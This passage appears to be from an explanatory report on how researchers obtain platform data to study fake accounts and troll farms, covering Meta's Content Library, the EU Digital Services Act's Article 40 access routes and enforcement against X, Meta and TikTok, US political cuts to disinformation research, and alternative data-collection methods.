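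Meta opened a new tool, the Meta Content Library, in 2023. It is a better source than CrowdTangle for some purposes, because it covers more public posts and supplies their view counts, but it is much harder to get into. Applicants must work for a university or a non-profit research organisation, which excludes most newsrooms, and the University of Michigan reviews applications on Meta's behalf. Successful applicants do most of their analysis in a secure online environment and can take out the results but not the posts.

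These rules protect users, but they make it difficult to combine Facebook posts with data from other platforms or run an existing detector on them. The library also includes personal profiles only if they are public and have more than a minimum number of followers (originally 25,000, since lowered), so most fake profiles would not qualify. It can show what a troll farm's Page posted and how many views the posts got, but not who runs the Page or who shared its posts.

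### Privacy and the platforms' other reasons

Meta's caution dates largely from the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, had built a personality quiz that collected data from the people who took it and from their Facebook friends. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. After the scandal became public, Facebook sharply restricted its APIs, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty in the United States over its handling of users' privacy.

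The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a good argument for vetting researchers, because a researcher passed on the data. It is a weaker argument for restricting access to public posts, because Kogan's quiz collected information about quiz-takers' friends who had never agreed to share it. When the EU was drafting its rules on access, platforms argued that researchers would be careless with sensitive data. Weller replied, as Bruns reports, that the same companies regularly sell such data.

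The platforms also have commercial reasons to restrict access to their data. In 2023 Reddit objected to AI companies training their models on its users' posts for free, and introduced charges for heavy use of its API. A company could address both this objection and the privacy argument without refusing academics, by having them sign contracts that forbid reselling the data or training commercial models on it. A company that expects critical findings has another reason to refuse academics, though outsiders cannot tell how much this affects its decision.

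### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

In the EU, access no longer depends only on the companies' goodwill. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Article 40 requires them to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public security.

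The article creates two routes to platform data. Under paragraph 12, in force since 2023, researchers apply directly to the platform for data that is already public. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *DSA data access for researchers* (2025), applicants do not have to work for a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need for their research.

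Under paragraph 4, researchers can request non-public data, which includes most of the evidence on fake accounts. The European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025) reports that this route opened on 29 October 2025, when the delegated act setting out the detailed rules took effect. National regulators decide who qualifies. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They repeat the four above and add that the applicant must belong to a research organisation, study risks in the EU and publish the results free of charge.

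The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform is based, which makes the decision in either case. If that regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and must propose an alternative if it does. It can ask only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

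The security exception could matter a great deal for research on bots, because a platform could plausibly argue that any leak of its login and device records would reveal to bot operators how it catches them. Researchers also have to guess what data a company stores before they can ask for it. The law requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called those produced so far superficial. Weller recommended the work of Jeff Allen, who wrote Facebook's internal study of troll farms and has since mapped the kinds of data platforms hold.

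### How many requests regulators have granted

As of mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any request for non-public data, according to Bruns's report of Weller's talk. The last official count dates from 19 May, when regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that a Commission official confirmed in May that nobody had yet obtained access.

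Demand was also far lower than expected. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025) covered 116 researchers. Of these, 103 planned to apply within the first year and expected to submit 602 applications in total, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*. Forty-nine applications in less than seven months is about 88 a year, or a seventh of what those 103 researchers alone had planned.

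The paperwork probably explains part of the gap. One team requested data from TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and described the process in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The team applied through the Dutch regulator and received a rejection from the Irish regulator on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. The application failed five of the seven conditions. For example, it did not give enough evidence of the team's independence from commercial interests or of its data security. Two members had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so newcomers could easily do worse.

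Somebody has to check who is asking for people's private data, and the first applications to any new system take longest. But the rules also require a separate application for each platform, which particularly burdens research on influence operations, since operators often work on several platforms at once. The law also does not cover every platform they use. Telegram is not on the Commission's list, and Reddit was added only on 31 August 2026, with its new duties starting four months later.

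Whether researchers can get public data depends heavily on the company. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* describes a first year of inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data. In another conference report, Bruns writes that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

### What the Commission has decided about X, Meta and TikTok

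X is the only one of the three that the Commission has fined. On 5 December 2025 it imposed a penalty of €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, of which €40 million was for obstructing researchers. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision in January 2026, and Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, went through it in detail. (Both work for organisations that campaign for or monitor such access.)

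For five months after the duty took effect, X had no procedure for assessing researchers' applications for data and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled them part-time. X steered rejected applicants towards its paid service, where the same level of access cost $5,000 a month. Its terms also forbade scraping (using a program to copy what is visible on a website). The Commission found that the charges and the ban on scraping broke the law.

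X argued that "systemic risk" concerned only the platform's own design, so a study of how malicious users exploit the platform was not a study of systemic risk. This argument would have excluded most of the research on bots and trolls. X also turned away researchers outside the EU. The Commission rejected both positions. Marsh and Seiling explain that an American who collects posts about influence operations in several countries can qualify if the work helps people understand the risks to elections in the EU.

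In July 2026 X promised eligible researchers free access, faster decisions and an end to the contractual ban on their scraping, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The national regulators' joint board had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit meant to check it. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan. It is also challenging the fine in court with the US government's support, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports.

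The cases against Meta and TikTok have not got as far. In October 2025 the European Commission announced that both appeared to be breaking the rules on public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to Slaughter and May's *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA*, the concern was that the companies' procedures and tools left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A preliminary finding is an accusation to which a company can still reply. By 6 November 2026 the Commission had neither fined the two companies nor formally ruled that they had broken the law.

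Meta did make binding commitments on 30 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, they cover how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions, which were separate parts of the same case.

Britain has no equivalent of Article 40 in operation. A taskforce there concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

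### Political pressure in the United States

American research groups have lost political support as well as data. Republican politicians accuse them of helping the government to censor Americans. They argue that officials may not suppress lawful speech themselves, so they passed complaints to academics, who passed them to platforms. Sarah Rogers, the Under Secretary of State for Public Diplomacy, repeated this accusation in August 2026, when she released documents from the Global Engagement Center, formerly the State Department's office for countering foreign propaganda. Rogers claimed that the center had engaged in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election.

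The supposed proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, which DiResta helped run from Stanford. By DiResta's account, the center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media and none of which asked for anything to be removed. The partnership thought nine were worth raising with a platform, and the platforms made their own decisions.

Nine referrals are very weak evidence of a censorship programme. The critics have a stronger case against the partnership's other work, much of which concerned claims by Americans about their own election. According to its final report in 2021, platforms labelled, removed or restricted about 35% of the links the partnership reported to them. A private group is free to report posts, and labelling a post does not delete it, but people who distrust academics as judges of political speech can reasonably object to this arrangement.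 In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in a related case had no standing to sue, so it did not settle whether officials had put unlawful pressure on platforms.

This objection applies to reporting posts, not to studying them. The cuts have affected both:

- Congress let the Global Engagement Center's mandate expire in December 2024. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025, saying that it had spent millions of dollars to silence Americans.
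- The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, citing other priorities and the risk of abuse.
- The National Science Foundation ended grants for research on misinformation in April 2025. It said that it would not fund work that could be used to infringe on free speech.

Stanford had already reduced its programme in 2024, after subpoenas and lawsuits, and did not renew DiResta's contract. OSoMe's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) mentions funding difficulties and researchers targeted for their work, although the observatory continues with money from the Knight Foundation and others.

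The main loss to the evidence on bots and trolls is in identifying who runs them. The government had intelligence that neither platforms nor academics could collect, and its tips helped platforms find networks. Its judgements also needed outside checks, because a government has its own reasons to blame a rival. With fewer official and independent investigators, the public depends more on what companies decide to announce. Still, the two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. Rogers praised X's August takedown as a move towards exposing propaganda, and DiResta replied that Stanford and the old Twitter had been exposing it all along.

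### Other ways to get data

Researchers have several methods that do not depend on an API. Each captures a different part of the problem:

| Method | What it can show about fake accounts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data donation | What volunteers posted, followed and sometimes watched | Who ran the accounts they saw |
| Browser extensions | Posts that appeared on volunteers' screens | Most use of phone apps |
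| Test accounts | What a platform recommends, and whether it removes known fakes | How real users react |
| Survey panels | Links between exposure and opinions or votes | The fake accounts themselves, unless others identify them |
| Joint studies | Potentially all of these, with login records | Whatever the company does not share |

In a data donation, users ask a platform for a copy of their own records, as European law entitles them to do, and pass it to researchers. The copy can include data that no API has offered, such as the list of videos a person watched on TikTok. Researchers can use this method to study audiences but not operators, because people who run troll farms will not donate their records.

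Donation projects are also often too small to measure exposure to trolls, because exposure is so uneven. In the 2016 survey of American Twitter users, 1% of respondents received 70% of the exposures to Russian trolls. If exposure is that concentrated, a project with 100 randomly chosen volunteers has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including nobody from that 1%. It could then greatly underestimate total exposure, even if it measured its volunteers' exposure accurately.

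Browser extensions installed by volunteers record posts as they appear on the screen, so they come closer than follower lists to what people saw. They also collect posts by the volunteers' friends, who have not agreed to take part, and Facebook has used this as a reason to stop such projects. Marsh and Seiling mention that in 2021 Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch, a German research group that had been studying Instagram with such an extension. AlgorithmWatch then ended its Instagram project.

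Test accounts let researchers be certain that an account is fake, which is otherwise rare. In 2019, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia spent €300 on fake comments, likes, views and followers from commercial sellers. About four fifths of them were still online four weeks later. This result measures how much known manipulation a platform fails to remove. Meta's claim to find 99.9% of the fake accounts it removes cannot measure this, because it covers only accounts that were removed. But the test applies to cheap commercial services, and a state-run operation may be harder or easier to catch.

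None of these methods lets researchers trace a link from a fake account through other people's feeds. Scraping can collect more of the public record, and will be safer in the EU if X keeps its promise, but it cannot recover accounts that a platform has already deleted. Weller advises combining scraping, data donations and APIs with whatever researchers obtain through the DSA.

### How independent joint studies are

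A joint study with a platform can get around nearly all these limits, as Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election did. Meta gave the academics the final say over the papers, did not pay them, and agreed to let them register their plans in advance.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In *Science* in 2023, he judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. Meta's staff knew what data the company stored, but the academics could request only what they knew or guessed existed. This is a particular problem in research on fake accounts, because a company can give researchers full freedom on one question and never release the records they need for another.

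A company can also change its platform in the middle of a study. In 2024 a group including Botometer co-developer Filippo Menczer criticised one of the project's experiments, which had compared Facebook's usual ranking of posts with a chronological feed. The experiment was running when Facebook introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the usual ranking may have shown people less unreliable news than in normal months.

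A company's honest mistakes are harder to catch when it is the only source of the data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out the roughly half of its American users whose political leanings it had not estimated. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the problem because the numbers did not match a report Facebook had published. Without that report, the error might have affected papers for years.

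Vetted access under the EU's Digital Services Act would avoid some of these problems, because the researcher chooses the question and a regulator, not the company, approves the request. The company would still prepare the data, which could be incomplete or inaccurate. A regulator could reduce that risk by having an auditor compare a sample of what researchers received with the company's internal records.
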